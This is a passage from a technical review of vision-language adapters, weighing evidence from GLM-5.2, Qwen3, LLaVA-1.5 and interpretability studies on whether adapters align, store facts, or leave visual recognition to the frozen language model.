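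Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this agreement is coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car. Among millions, its nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make. When the collection grew to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when the lists of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The two kinds of model seem to group broad categories similarly but arrange the details differently.

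They also found that among newer language models, better scores on reasoning tests no longer go with closer agreement with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied in November that the captions partly explain this. The correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. Better captions also raised the overlap above 0.3, still below the roughly 0.5 reached by pairs of models of the same kind.

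Shared coarse structure fits the results with BEIT, whose adapter conveyed the kind of animal but not the species. An adapter can still convey finer distinctions, because a trained matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, which can make them usable even if the two models rank neighbours differently. The hypothesis also applies less directly to most real adapters, which feed the language model at its input, because Herbst and colleagues found the agreement mainly in the later layers of both models.

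*Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* (Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct support. The researchers trained a linear map in the opposite direction, from a frozen language model's vectors to those of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. They trained the map on some classes of animals, aircraft and other objects, and tested it on others. Average accuracy was 45.0 percent with the best language model, compared with 4.5 percent when arbitrary codes replaced the language model's vectors. A map that had memorized its training classes would have failed on the new ones, so the two models must share some structure that a linear map can carry over. Accuracy also rose with the language model's general ability (r = 0.77).

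Gröger and colleagues tried to do without adapter training. Their method, PORTAL, needs no captions. It finds the 512 directions in which the encoder's vectors vary most and pairs them, in order of size, with the 512 directions in which the language model's word embeddings vary most. It then adjusts the average and the spread to match. After the usual second stage of training, they measured average scores between 96 and 106 percent of those with a normally trained adapter, across seven pairings of encoder and language model. The shortfalls were mostly in reading text and charts.

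PORTAL pairs directions only by how much they vary, so it has no way to map the encoder's direction for "dog" to anything near the word "dog". The connection between pictures and words must come from the second stage, which also trains the language model. After that stage, an adapter with random weights did about as well as a trained one in three of the seven pairings. These results are good evidence that the first stage contributes little when the language model is trained later, but they can't show what an adapter does for a language model that stays frozen.

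### GLM-5.2 and its adapter

Lee and colleagues (October 2026) kept both networks frozen and used a far larger language model than Merullo and colleagues had. They connected the image encoder of Moonshot AI's multimodal model Kimi K2.6, which has about 0.4 billion parameters, to the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. Baseten, where Lee and colleagues work, lists the layer sizes in its model card, *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*. The adapter merges patches into vectors of 4,608 numbers and converts these into visual tokens of 6,144 numbers. Its two matrices hold 4,608 × 4,608 + 4,608 × 6,144 weights, or about 49.5 million, which is 0.007 percent of the language model's size.

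Training had two stages, and both changed only the adapter's weights. In the first, the adapter learned from 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public collections. In the second, Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning, giving the system pictures of written maths problems and rewarding it for reasoning its way to a correct answer. They did the same, with some differences in the training set-up, for Nemotron-3-Ultra, a language model with 550 billion parameters. BLINK, one of their benchmarks, consists of visual tasks that people find easy, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera.

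| Benchmark (% correct) | Guessing | GLM-5.2 blind | GLM-5.2 with images | Nemotron blind | Nemotron with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

The margins of error are about 2 to 3 points, so the gains on the first three benchmarks are real, but GLM-5.2's 1.8-point gain with several images could be due to chance. A later adapter for GLM-5.3, a newer version of the language model, scored 62.9 percent on MMMU-Pro with the images and 41.9 percent without them. When Lee and colleagues covered the images in very heavy noise, accuracy dropped to 41.3 percent, about the same as with no image.

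The two large language models have almost identical MMMU-Pro scores with images. Lee and colleagues think this reflects a limit set by the benchmark, but it could also come from the encoder, which both systems share. GLM-5.3's higher score suggests that the limit isn't firm, although the test settings differed.

To see what the language model contributes, Lee and colleagues trained adapters for four sizes of Qwen3, a family of text-only models, with the same encoder, data and settings each time.

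| Language model | MMMU-Pro (%) | MMMU (%) | BLINK, one image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 31.9 | 49.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.3 | 63.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 45.3 | 62.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.4 | 64.2 | 52.6 |

MMMU-Pro accuracy rises by 13 points between the 4-billion and 14-billion models and then levels off. The blind scores stay flat across the four sizes, so the rise doesn't come from better guessing. The larger models make better use of what is probably much the same visual information. On BLINK's single-image tasks, which depend more on perception and less on academic knowledge, the rise is smaller, and GLM-5.2 does no better than the 32-billion Qwen3 model despite being more than twenty times as large. These results are what we would expect if the adapter only aligns, the language model supplies the knowledge and reasoning, and the encoder limits the perception.

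### Where the images didn't help

The results with several images are harder to reconcile with this view. GLM-5.2 can compare two paragraphs of text, so if the adapter simply made pictures readable, GLM-5.2 should be able to compare two pictures in much the same way. But on eight BLINK tasks that require comparing images, only one score was clearly above the blind control, and two were below it. The adapter had trained only on single images, and Lee and colleagues conclude that such training doesn't produce the ability to compare images.

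Part of the failure came from missing answers. With several images in the prompt, the scoring program could not find an answer in 44.5 percent of GLM-5.2's responses, compared with 1.7 percent without images, and it replaced each missing answer with a random choice. If those random choices were right about as often as chance predicts, the readable answers were right about 42 percent of the time, which is still only slightly better than the blind score. Nemotron also left many responses without a readable answer, but its score rose by 8.8 points with the images. Some ability to compare images can therefore appear without training on comparisons, depending on the language model. Training only the adapter on comparisons later improved GLM-5.2's scores, which is one of the main arguments for the rival view that adapters learn something of their own.

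GLM-5.2 did worse with the image than without it on one single-image task, relative reflectance, which asks which of two marked points lies on a darker surface, regardless of the lighting. It scored 42.5 percent without the image and 28.4 percent with it. The score without the image must come from a tendency to choose certain answers, and Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the image led the model away from that tendency. Perhaps the model compared how bright the points looked without accounting for shadows. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which has the same encoder, scored 41.0 percent with the image, so the encoder's output alone doesn't make the error inevitable. On the other single-image tasks, the image improved GLM-5.2's scores, by amounts ranging from 4 points for locating objects to 24 for judging spatial relations.

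### What the adapter inherited

In the GLM-5.2 result, the vision encoder joined to the text-only model had already been trained with another language model. *Kimi K2.5*, a reference page about the previous version of Kimi, describes a model that learned from text and images together from an early stage. Such training probably shaped the encoder's output to suit a language model. This is compatible with the view that an adapter only aligns, which places perceptual knowledge in the encoder, wherever the encoder got it. But the result can't support the platonic hypothesis, which concerns networks trained separately. Encoders such as BEIT and DINOv2 provide better evidence on that hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed. BEIT did badly with a linear map, as DINOv2 did in Shen and colleagues' comparison, though Krojer and colleagues could interpret most visual tokens from a DINOv2 encoder after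 training only a three-layer adapter.

Lee and colleagues also started from Kimi's adapter. Kimi and the new language model share many tokens, so the researchers used the two embeddings of each shared token to fit a linear map from one embedding space to the other. They built this map into the adapter's second layer. The first layer, with about 21 million of the adapter's 49.5 million weights, began as an exact copy of Kimi's. If adapters can store knowledge, this one may have held some before it was trained on any conversations about images. A run from random weights would show how much this starting point mattered, but Lee and colleagues don't report one.

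The fitted map was poor, at least for the Qwen3 models, where they measured it. Its squared error was 77 to 89 percent of the error from predicting zero for every embedding. Even when two language models are both trained on text and share tokens, a linear map can't closely match one model's input embeddings to the other's. Most of the adapter's adjustment to its new language model therefore had to come from training.

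For that training, a third model, the newer multimodal Kimi K3, generated questions and answers from each image. The adapter therefore learned from Kimi K3's account of the images, including its selection of details and any outside facts it added.

This history complicates Baseten's report that GLM-5.2 could identify people in photographs who were never mentioned in the adapter's training data. If the report is right, the adapter can't have learned those names from the 131,072 conversations. GLM-5.2 presumably knew of the people from text, but something had to connect each face with a name. The simplest explanation is that Kimi's encoder, or the adapter copied from Kimi, had already learned to represent well-known faces in a way that leads a language model to the right name. Baseten gives no count of successes and failures.

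The blind control can't show where such knowledge is, because removing the image also removes the visual tokens and with them anything the adapter's weights might contribute. The 14.5-point gain on MMMU-Pro combines the contributions of the encoder and the adapter. To separate them, researchers would have to change the encoder while keeping the language model and training data fixed, as Merullo and colleagues did. The closest comparison for GLM-5.2 is a separate project, *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, which connects the same frozen language model to the image encoder of Google's Gemma 4 through a larger adapter. It scored 52.0 percent on MMMU, below even the 63.6 percent that Lee and colleagues measured without images. The two projects used different training data and test settings, so the encoder may have little to do with the difference.

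## The view that an adapter learns something of its own

After the main GLM-5.2 experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to teach the system one visual skill at a time. They trained the finished adapter for ten passes over 1,000 examples of a single task, again keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. On several tasks, accuracy rose from near chance to well above it. If an adapter only made the encoder's output readable, the first round of training should have left much less to gain.

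### New visual skills from 1,000 examples

Lee and colleagues tested each skill on a holdout set of unseen examples similar to the training examples, and on the matching BLINK task. For BLINK, they joined each question's pictures into one image and took the answer option the model gave the highest probability. This avoided the missing answers that had complicated the earlier results with several images.

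| Skill trained | Holdout (%) | Same BLINK task (%) | Other 13 BLINK tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual correspondence | 19.2 → 64.0 | 26.2 → 56.4 | 41.8 → 45.5 |
| Visual similarity | 60.8 → 89.2 | 57.8 → 84.4 | 39.1 → 45.0 |
| Art style | 51.2 → 81.6 | 53.8 → 76.9 | 39.5 → 42.1 |
| Semantic correspondence | 26.0 → 45.6 | 23.7 → 40.3 | 41.7 → 49.2 |
| Jigsaw | 42.4 → 81.6 | 50.7 → 56.7 | 39.5 → 39.3 |
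| Functional correspondence | 22.2 → 19.4 | 23.8 → 33.8 | 41.6 → 44.2 |

Visual correspondence means finding the same point in two pictures of the same scene. Semantic correspondence means matching parts of two objects of the same kind, such as the left ears of two dogs. Functional correspondence means matching parts that serve the same purpose, such as the handles of two different tools.

Some of the improvement has little to do with the skill being tested. Scores on the other 13 tasks also rose in most cases, by up to 7.4 points, probably because the adapter learned something useful for the whole test, such as how to present several pictures joined into one. But that effect is too small to explain the 30-point gain in visual correspondence or the 23-point gain in art style.

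On the jigsaw task, accuracy rose by 39 points on the holdout but only 6 on BLINK, so most of what the adapter learned seems to apply only to puzzles made like the training examples. On functional correspondence, accuracy did not measurably improve on the holdout but rose by 10 points on BLINK. That gain is weak evidence of a learned skill, because it comes from a single training run and amounts to roughly 14 questions, given BLINK's average of about 136 per task.

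The data-processing inequality implies that any distinction the system can now make was already present in the encoder's output. The comparison between the pictures must happen in the encoder or the language model, because the adapter handles each small block of patches separately. The adapter most likely learned to pass on details, such as the exact texture around a point, that it had mostly lost or weakened when it was trained on general conversations about images. In the terms used earlier, this is new access to an existing perceptual distinction.

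A second set of runs, in which Lee and colleagues repeated the training with the same encoder and Qwen3 32B, supports this reading. Visual correspondence improved almost as much as with GLM-5.2, from 26.2 to 53.5 percent. Semantic correspondence rose only from 26.6 to 28.1 percent, compared with a gain of 16.5 points with GLM-5.2. If the adapter held the whole skill, the choice of language model should matter less. With only one run per skill, though, some of the difference could be luck.

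Two experiments would help settle the matter. A linear probe trained to match points from the encoder's output would show how much of the skill was already present in the encoder. Training a fixed soft prompt on the same 1,000 examples would show how much of the gain comes from just indicating the type of task to the language model. Lee and colleagues report neither experiment for these skills.

The distinction between access and knowledge may not matter much to someone trying to fix an error. The system could match points only after the extra training, which required no change to the encoder or the language model.

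### An adapter that switches off reasoning

The adapter can also learn how the language model should behave, which the encoder's output contains no information about. GLM-5.2 and the Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning between two markers before they answer. In the first stage of adapter training, every example answer had these markers with nothing between them, and the adapter for Qwen3 4B learned from this to suppress written reasoning.

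Lee and colleagues measured the effect on the Qwen3 models with reasoning mode switched on. On MMMU-Pro, the 8-billion-parameter model reasoned in only 26 percent of its responses, the 14-billion model in 81 percent and the 32-billion model in 62 percent. On BLINK's single-image tasks, the 4-billion model never reasoned.

A soft prompt explains how this can happen. The k-th visual token for a picture x can be split into two parts:

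zₖ(x) = mₖ + rₖ(x)

Here mₖ is the average of that token over all pictures, and rₖ(x) is how the token for this picture differs from that average. Because mₖ is the same for every picture, it can act like a fixed instruction placed before every question. Training can lower the loss if mₖ makes the language model skip its reasoning while rₖ(x) describes the picture. Lee and colleagues did not measure the two parts separately, and the instruction may be mixed in with the visual content.

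The second stage of training, reinforcement learning on pictures of maths problems, brought the reasoning back. For each problem the system wrote eight responses, and each response earned a reward:

R = v(0.25f + 0.25r + 0.5c)

Each term is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The term f requires a single complete reasoning block, r requires some text inside that block, and c requires a correct final answer. The factor v is 1 only if the response contains both reasoning and an answer, so a correct answer without reasoning scores zero.

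The program then subtracts the average reward of the group of eight from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one response reaches the right answer through reasoning and gets a reward of 1, while the other seven give an answer immediately and get 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the first response scores about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Training changes the adapter to make the language model more likely to write responses like the first.

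The smallest Qwen3 model began this stage with an average reward of zero and the largest with 0.72. After 150 updates, the gap between the models had shrunk to 0.14. MMMU-Pro accuracy rose from 26.5 to 31.9 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 35.6 to 41.3 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy barely changed for the two larger models, which had kept more of their reasoning. This suggests that the gains came mostly from recovered reasoning, not better vision.

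Lee and colleagues call behaviour trained into an adapter "weak" because it works like an instruction in the prompt, and a stronger instruction can override it. In the larger Qwen3 models, for example, switching on reasoning mode was often enough to make them reason despite the adapter. The behaviour also requires an image. If a developer trained an adapter to make a model refuse certain requests, the adapter would have no effect when a user typed one of those requests without a picture.

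### How many facts an adapter could hold

An adapter's weights could store facts, which are different from visual skills and answering habits. Research on language models gives a rough idea of how many facts would fit.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on invented biographies and estimated that the models stored about 2 bits of information per parameter if training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit if it presented each fact 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for its small models trained on random labels.

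The biographies give a convenient unit for these bits. Each person has one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, plus one of two pronouns. The city where the person works follows from the employer. Choosing one combination takes

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

The table applies these rates to two adapters and a language model. The last column leaves out the bits needed to store the people's names.

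| Trained part | Parameters | Bits at 1 per parameter | Bits at 2 | Bits at 3.6 | Biographies at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4's linear layer | 3.1 million | 3.1 million | 6.3 million | 11 million | 132,000 |
| GLM-5.2's adapter | 49.5 million | 49.5 million | 99 million | 178 million | 2.1 million |
| A 7-billion-parameter language model | 7 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 25 billion | 294 million |

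An adapter can therefore store much less than a language model. MiniGPT-4's layer could hold about 1/2,200 as much as the 7-billion-parameter model, and GLM-5.2's adapter about 1/140 as much. But even MiniGPT-4's layer could hold more than enough for a museum's catalogue or a company's list of products.

Real adapters probably hold far less than this. The estimates come from models in which training could change every weight, whereas an adapter can only affect the answer through a language model that stays fixed. Ordinary adapter training also repeats facts too rarely. Lee and colleagues trained their Qwen3 adapters for two passes over the conversations, so an adapter saw a fact just twice if it came up in only one conversation. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing one part useful text with seven parts junk cut the models' capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20, even with 100 repetitions.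 Most image captions would be junk for teaching an adapter who designed a particular tower.

### Editing only the adapter

Research on knowledge editing, which tries to change single answers without retraining the whole model, comes closer to a direct test. In *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) collected questions that BLIP-2 had answered wrongly and tried to correct the answers by changing one part of the system. They used MEND, in which a second network learns to turn a single corrected example into a change of weights. Accuracy on the corrected answers reached 99.4 percent when they edited the language model but 65.2 percent when they edited the Q-Former.

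Cheng and colleagues suggest that the Q-Former is harder to edit because it affects only the language model's input, while a change in the last layers affects the output directly. This doesn't fit well with their own results from ordinary fine-tuning, which were 61.0 percent for the Q-Former and 58.0 percent for the language model's last layer. MEND was designed for language models, which may explain much of the gap in its results. Many of the corrections concern what is visible in a picture, such as whether an object is a ladder or a barrier, so they provide little evidence about stored facts.

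Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *VLKEB*, edited models' answers about named people and places. One edit makes a model identify a photograph of Wichita Falls, a city in Texas, as Fort Smith, a city in Arkansas. In LLaVA-1.5, they made such edits by training only the projection layer, for ten steps per edit. The model then gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time, and 97.6 percent when shown a different photograph of the same subject. So the adapter had learned more than the exact pixels of one image.

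The edits also changed many answers that should have stayed the same. When Huang and colleagues asked about similar photographs of other subjects, the answer stayed the same in only 18.8 percent of cases. Answers to text-only questions, which bypass the projection layer, did not change.

A further test used questions about a fact connected with the new answer. After an edit that changes the model's answer for a photograph of Lionel Messi to Cristiano Ronaldo, the model should place the player in Saudi Arabia. LLaVA-1.5's score on such questions rose from 40.4 percent to 53.7 percent after an edit to the projection layer, but fell to 32.5 percent after an edit to a layer of the language model. The edited adapter seems to have given the language model access to facts it already had, by leading it to identify a different person or place. Editing the Q-Formers of BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 had no such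 effect, changing the score by less than two points.

Huang and colleagues then trained on the connected fact as well, for instance that the actor now named in the picture was born in Chicago, and the score for LLaVA-1.5 rose to 84.8 percent. The projection layer can only learn from examples with an image, so this training must have included the picture. This training comes close to writing a fact into an adapter, but the language model may already have known the actor's birthplace, and the test question was almost the same as the training question.

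Edits also interfere with one another. After Huang and colleagues made 100 further edits to the projection layer, only 69.6 percent of earlier edits still worked. At 2 bits per parameter, LLaVA-1.5's adapter has room for about 42 million bits, so a hundred short answers should not have filled it. More likely, the earlier edits were lost because they trained each edit alone, with nothing to protect the previous ones. Editing the language model's layer the same way led to similar forgetting.

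### Learned tokens for a new subject

Personalisation aims to teach a model about something that can't have been in its training data, such as a user's dog. In *Yo'LLaVA*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this by adding a few learned vectors to the input of LLaVA-1.5 while keeping almost all of the model's own weights fixed. For each subject, they trained a new name token, 16 further input vectors and the output weights that let the model write the name. They used five photographs of the subject and about 200 of other things, half of which looked similar to the subject.

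They also trained these vectors on questions about the subject's appearance, such as its colour, without including the photographs. With a photograph present, the model could get the answer from the image, so the vectors would not need to store it. Ordinary adapter training nearly always has this problem, because most of its questions are about things visible in the image.

The model then answered 88.3 percent of two-choice questions about its subjects correctly with no image. It scored 65.9 percent without the learned vectors and 79.0 percent with a person's written description of the subject. No language model could already have contained the colours of these particular toys and pets, so the learned vectors held facts new to the system. A frozen language model can evidently use new facts supplied as input vectors.

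In Yo'LLaVA, the learned vectors are in the prompt whenever the user mentions the subject's name. An adapter has a harder job because it would have to recognise the subject in the picture and produce the right vectors itself. *MyVLM*, by Alaluf, Richardson and colleagues, splits this job between a separate classifier that recognises the subject and a program that then adds one learned vector to the image's vectors. With LLaVA, this put the subject's name into 96.0 percent of captions for new photographs, compared with 46.2 percent when a language model rewrote ordinary captions to include the name.

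Alaluf and colleagues added the classifiers because they found that the frozen encoder's features did not separate a subject well enough from similar things. The features may be better than this finding suggests, since Nguyen and colleagues used no external classifier and scored 96.4 percent at recognising the objects in the MyVLM collection, against 93.8 percent for MyVLM. *Ego* (2026) also starts from the observation that recent vision-language models can follow the same object across several images, and it draws its descriptions of new subjects from vectors the model already computes.

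A two-layer adapter could combine these steps. Its first matrix could make one hidden number large only when a patch shows a particular tower, and its second matrix would then add a fixed vector to the visual token. That vector could carry a fact, as the learned vectors in Yo'LLaVA do. LLaVA-1.5's adapter has 4,096 hidden numbers, and combinations of them could stand for many more subjects. An adapter could therefore store facts this way, but ordinary training may never produce such an arrangement.

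### A clean test of a new fact

To show that an adapter has stored a new fact, an experiment has to rule out other sources of the fact. The facts should be invented and assigned at random. For example, researchers could give each of 1,000 little-known towers an opening year between 1900 and 1999. The language model should fail to give the year when the tower is named in text, and a linear probe should confirm that the encoder can tell the towers apart. The researchers would then train only the adapter, on photographs paired with questions about the year.

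The test would use new photographs and differently worded questions. Some questions should require a further step, such as working out which of two towers opened first, because an adapter that only triggers the right digits would probably fail them. A blind control would show whether the answers could be guessed, and photographs of other towers would show whether training had pushed every picture towards the same few years.

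None of the editing or personalisation studies above meets all these conditions. Huang and colleagues trained only the adapter, but mostly redirected pictures to people and places that the language model could already have learned about. Nguyen and colleagues used new facts, but stored them in the prompt. The experiment would take little compute compared with most adapter training. Storing one of 100 possible years takes about 6.6 bits, so the years for all 1,000 towers would take about 6,600 bits. LLaVA-1.5's adapter could hold 42 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, so if it failed to learn the years, lack of capacity would be an unlikely reason.

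## The view that the language model does the visual work

Some researchers credit the language model with most of the visual ability of a joined system. In their view, the adapter passes along vectors that describe the image but don't yet stand for concepts such as "dog" or "leaf disease", and the language model forms those concepts as the vectors pass through its layers. The adapter would then add no knowledge and wouldn't really translate. The early evidence for this view depends heavily on the tools used to interpret the vectors, and newer tools from 2026 give different results.

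### Neurons that turn image features into words

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, examined Merullo and colleagues' system, which connected the BEIT encoder to GPT-J. Schwettmann's team found the five word embeddings nearest each visual token and used a CLIP-based score to measure how well those words fitted the picture. The words scored 19.17, about the same as words near random vectors (19.22), while captions that GPT-J wrote from the same visual tokens scored 23.62. GPT-J could evidently use the visual tokens even though they were not close to any relevant words.

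The researchers then looked for the translation inside GPT-J. Each of its 28 layers has 16,384 units called neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by how active the neuron is. Decoding that fixed vector through the model's vocabulary shows which words the neuron makes more likely. To find the neurons behind a caption word c, Schwettmann and colleagues computed

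g = z · ∂y/∂z

where z is the neuron's activity at an image patch and y is the score GPT-J gives to c. A neuron gets a high g if it is active and its activity raises the score. One neuron in layer 14 responded to horses in pictures and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10. Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4 percent of the total, reduced the probability of the caption word by 80 percent on average. Switching off 6,400 random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

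The drop is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose the neurons for their influence on that word. The more important finding is that a model trained only on text has neurons that respond to particular things in pictures and promote matching words. But the experiment doesn't show whether a neuron that promotes "horses" detects a horse from simpler features or attaches a word to a horse signal already in the visual token.

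### Leaf diseases and a falling classifier score

Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, tried to find out which part of a system learns when it is trained on unfamiliar images. They used LLaVA-1.5 and four labelled image datasets covering 17 kinds of leaf disease, 47 textures, 23 kinds of skin disease, and 4 categories of photographs posted during humanitarian crises. They prompted the model to choose one label from a randomly ordered list of the possible labels.

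They trained two versions of the system on each collection, each with one pass over the data. One version updated only the adapter, and the other updated both the adapter and the language model. The image encoder stayed frozen in both.

Verma and colleagues measured what the adapter's output contained by training a separate small classifier on it. The classifier averaged an image's visual tokens into one vector and predicted the label from that vector. They trained a new classifier of the same design for each version of the adapter.

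The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the classes. For each class, F1 combines the share of the class's images that the system finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Domain | Scores from | Original LLaVA-1.5 | Adapter trained | Adapter and language model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases | Whole system | 0.106 | 0.222 | 0.598 |
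| | Separate classifier | 0.570 | 0.413 | 0.535 |
| Textures | Whole system | 0.188 | 0.451 | 0.745 |
| | Separate classifier | 0.640 | 0.474 | 0.621 |
| Skin diseases | Whole system | 0.066 | 0.293 | 0.495 |
| | Separate classifier | 0.311 | 0.218 | 0.253 |
| Humanitarian | Whole system | 0.517 | 0.623 | 0.795 |
| | Separate classifier | 0.750 | 0.603 | 0.724 |

Training only the adapter on leaf diseases doubled the system's score, from 0.106 to 0.222, but the classifier's score on the adapter's output fell from 0.570 to 0.413. The same happened in every domain. Verma and colleagues reason that if the adapter had learned to pick out signs of disease, its output should have become easier to classify. Since it became harder, they conclude that the language model identifies the diseases, even when its weights are frozen, and that the adapter only learns to make better use of knowledge already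 in the language model.

The original system was not using all the information it had. CLIP, which supplies LLaVA's image encoder, scored 0.417 on leaf diseases by matching each picture to the nearest label, with no training on the task, while LLaVA-1.5 scored a quarter of that.

### Why the falling score doesn't show where recognition happens

The classifier's score measures only what that classifier can extract from the averaged visual tokens, which can be much less than the tokens contain. On skin disease, after adapter training, the classifier scored 0.218 and the whole system scored 0.293. The frozen language model gets all its information about the image from the visual tokens, so they must contain enough information for a score of at least 0.293. That is close to the 0.311 that the classifier reached before training, so the tokens may have lost very little. When both parts were trained,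 the whole system beat the classifier in all four domains.

The classifier probably does worse partly because it averages the visual tokens. If a diseased spot covers 6 of a leaf's 576 patches, it contributes about one percent of the average, but a language model can give the tokens for those six patches much more weight. Adapter training might also have concentrated the useful signal in fewer tokens, which would help the language model and hurt the classifier.

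The gain from 0.106 to 0.222 also doesn't establish this conclusion. The language model's weights were identical before and after adapter training, so the change in the adapter must have caused the whole gain. The adapter may have made signs of disease easier for the language model to use, or it may have partly learned to make the model answer with a label from the list. Either way, it learned something the system needed. Verma and colleagues' results are good evidence that better answers don't require visual tokens that are easier for an outside classifier to sort, but they don't show which part of the system recognises the disease.

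### What visual tokens are compared with

Another approach is to look for words in the vectors at the image positions, layer by layer, usually with the logit lens. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final vector with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same comparison to vectors from earlier layers. For a vector h at some layer, the score of a word with output vector u is u · h, and the highest-scoring words serve as a description of h.

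Neo and colleagues used this method to find words for image content in LLaVA-1.5. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives an example from LLaVA in which the visual tokens for a plate produce nothing useful in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. A natural conclusion is that the language model identified the object as a plate between the early and middle layers.

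But the logit lens can only find a concept that is already in the form the last layer uses to choose words. It also picks up the language model's expectations about text. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that late visual tokens mostly decoded to commas, articles and prepositions. After it removed a component that the tokens' vectors shared with text in general, the same positions decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

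Krojer and colleagues found a similar problem with pictures of text. On a patch showing the word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato", a likely next word, rather than the word in the picture.

Krojer and colleagues' own method, LatentLens, compares visual tokens with words in context. The vector for "stories" in "building with many stories" differs from the vector for the same word in a sentence about books, and the difference grows as the language model processes the sentence. Krojer and colleagues ran about 3 million short image descriptions through each language model and stored the vectors of individual words at eight layers. For each visual token, LatentLens finds the stored vectors that point in the most similar direction. For example, a patch of a church tower matched the word "clocks" in a description of a large tower with clocks.

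GPT-5 then judged whether any of the top five words fitted the patch or the rest of the picture. The results below are averages over all tested layers in 15 vision-language models.

| Method | Compares visual tokens with | Visual tokens judged interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Output vectors of single tokens | 24 |
| Input embeddings | Input vectors of single tokens | 32 |
| LatentLens | Words in sentences, at several layers | 68 |

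The standard is fairly lenient, because a word counts even if it describes something elsewhere in the picture. Still, about two-thirds or more of the interpretations named something visible in the patch itself, and the judge agreed with human annotators 84 percent of the time. An adapter that had barely begun training scored only 12 percent, so the method doesn't find fitting words for arbitrary vectors.

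Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, give a much lower figure. Their method, EmbedLens, which uses input embeddings, found the correct object label for only about 2 percent of the visual tokens inside objects when they entered LLaVA-1.5's language model, and for about 10 percent after layer 7. They counted only the exact label from the dataset, so a patch of a dog's ear that matched "ear" would have failed. They also found that about 40 percent of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens are nearly the same for every image. Removing the largest group of these, about 30 percent of all visual tokens, raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. Newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 don't have these groups.

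### Visual tokens that resemble half-processed text

LatentLens stores words from several layers, so it can also show which stage of text processing a visual token resembles. In most of their models, Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input were closest to text from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, and not to text from the earliest layers, as they had expected. They call this the "Mid-Layer Leap".

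A word's input embedding is the same in every sentence, so the language model needs several layers to determine which sense is meant. A visual token needs less of this processing because its encoder has already combined information from the whole picture. This would explain why older methods failed at the input. They compared visual tokens with isolated words, but the adapter's output was closer to words already interpreted in context. This difference may also affect the recall of facts about a pictured thing, if the language model normally retrieves them in its early layers.

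Visual tokens also change little in the early layers. In Krojer and colleagues' frozen models, the similarity between a text token and its own input embedding often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For visual tokens, it often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers. Part of the reason is that visual tokens were often 10 to 100 times as long, as vectors, as text tokens. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, and the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. When Fan and colleagues shrank LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them about as much as text tokens, and the system performed worse at image understanding.

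The order in which interpretable tokens appear during training also counts against the idea that the language model has to build the concepts. Krojer and colleagues followed one of their adapters:

| Training examples | Layers 0–1, interpretable (%) | Layers 2–31, interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| 8,000 | 67.0 | 17.0 |
| 48,000 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| 96,000 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

After 8,000 examples, most visual tokens were interpretable at the start of the language model but not in its deeper layers. If the deeper layers formed the concepts, we would expect the opposite.

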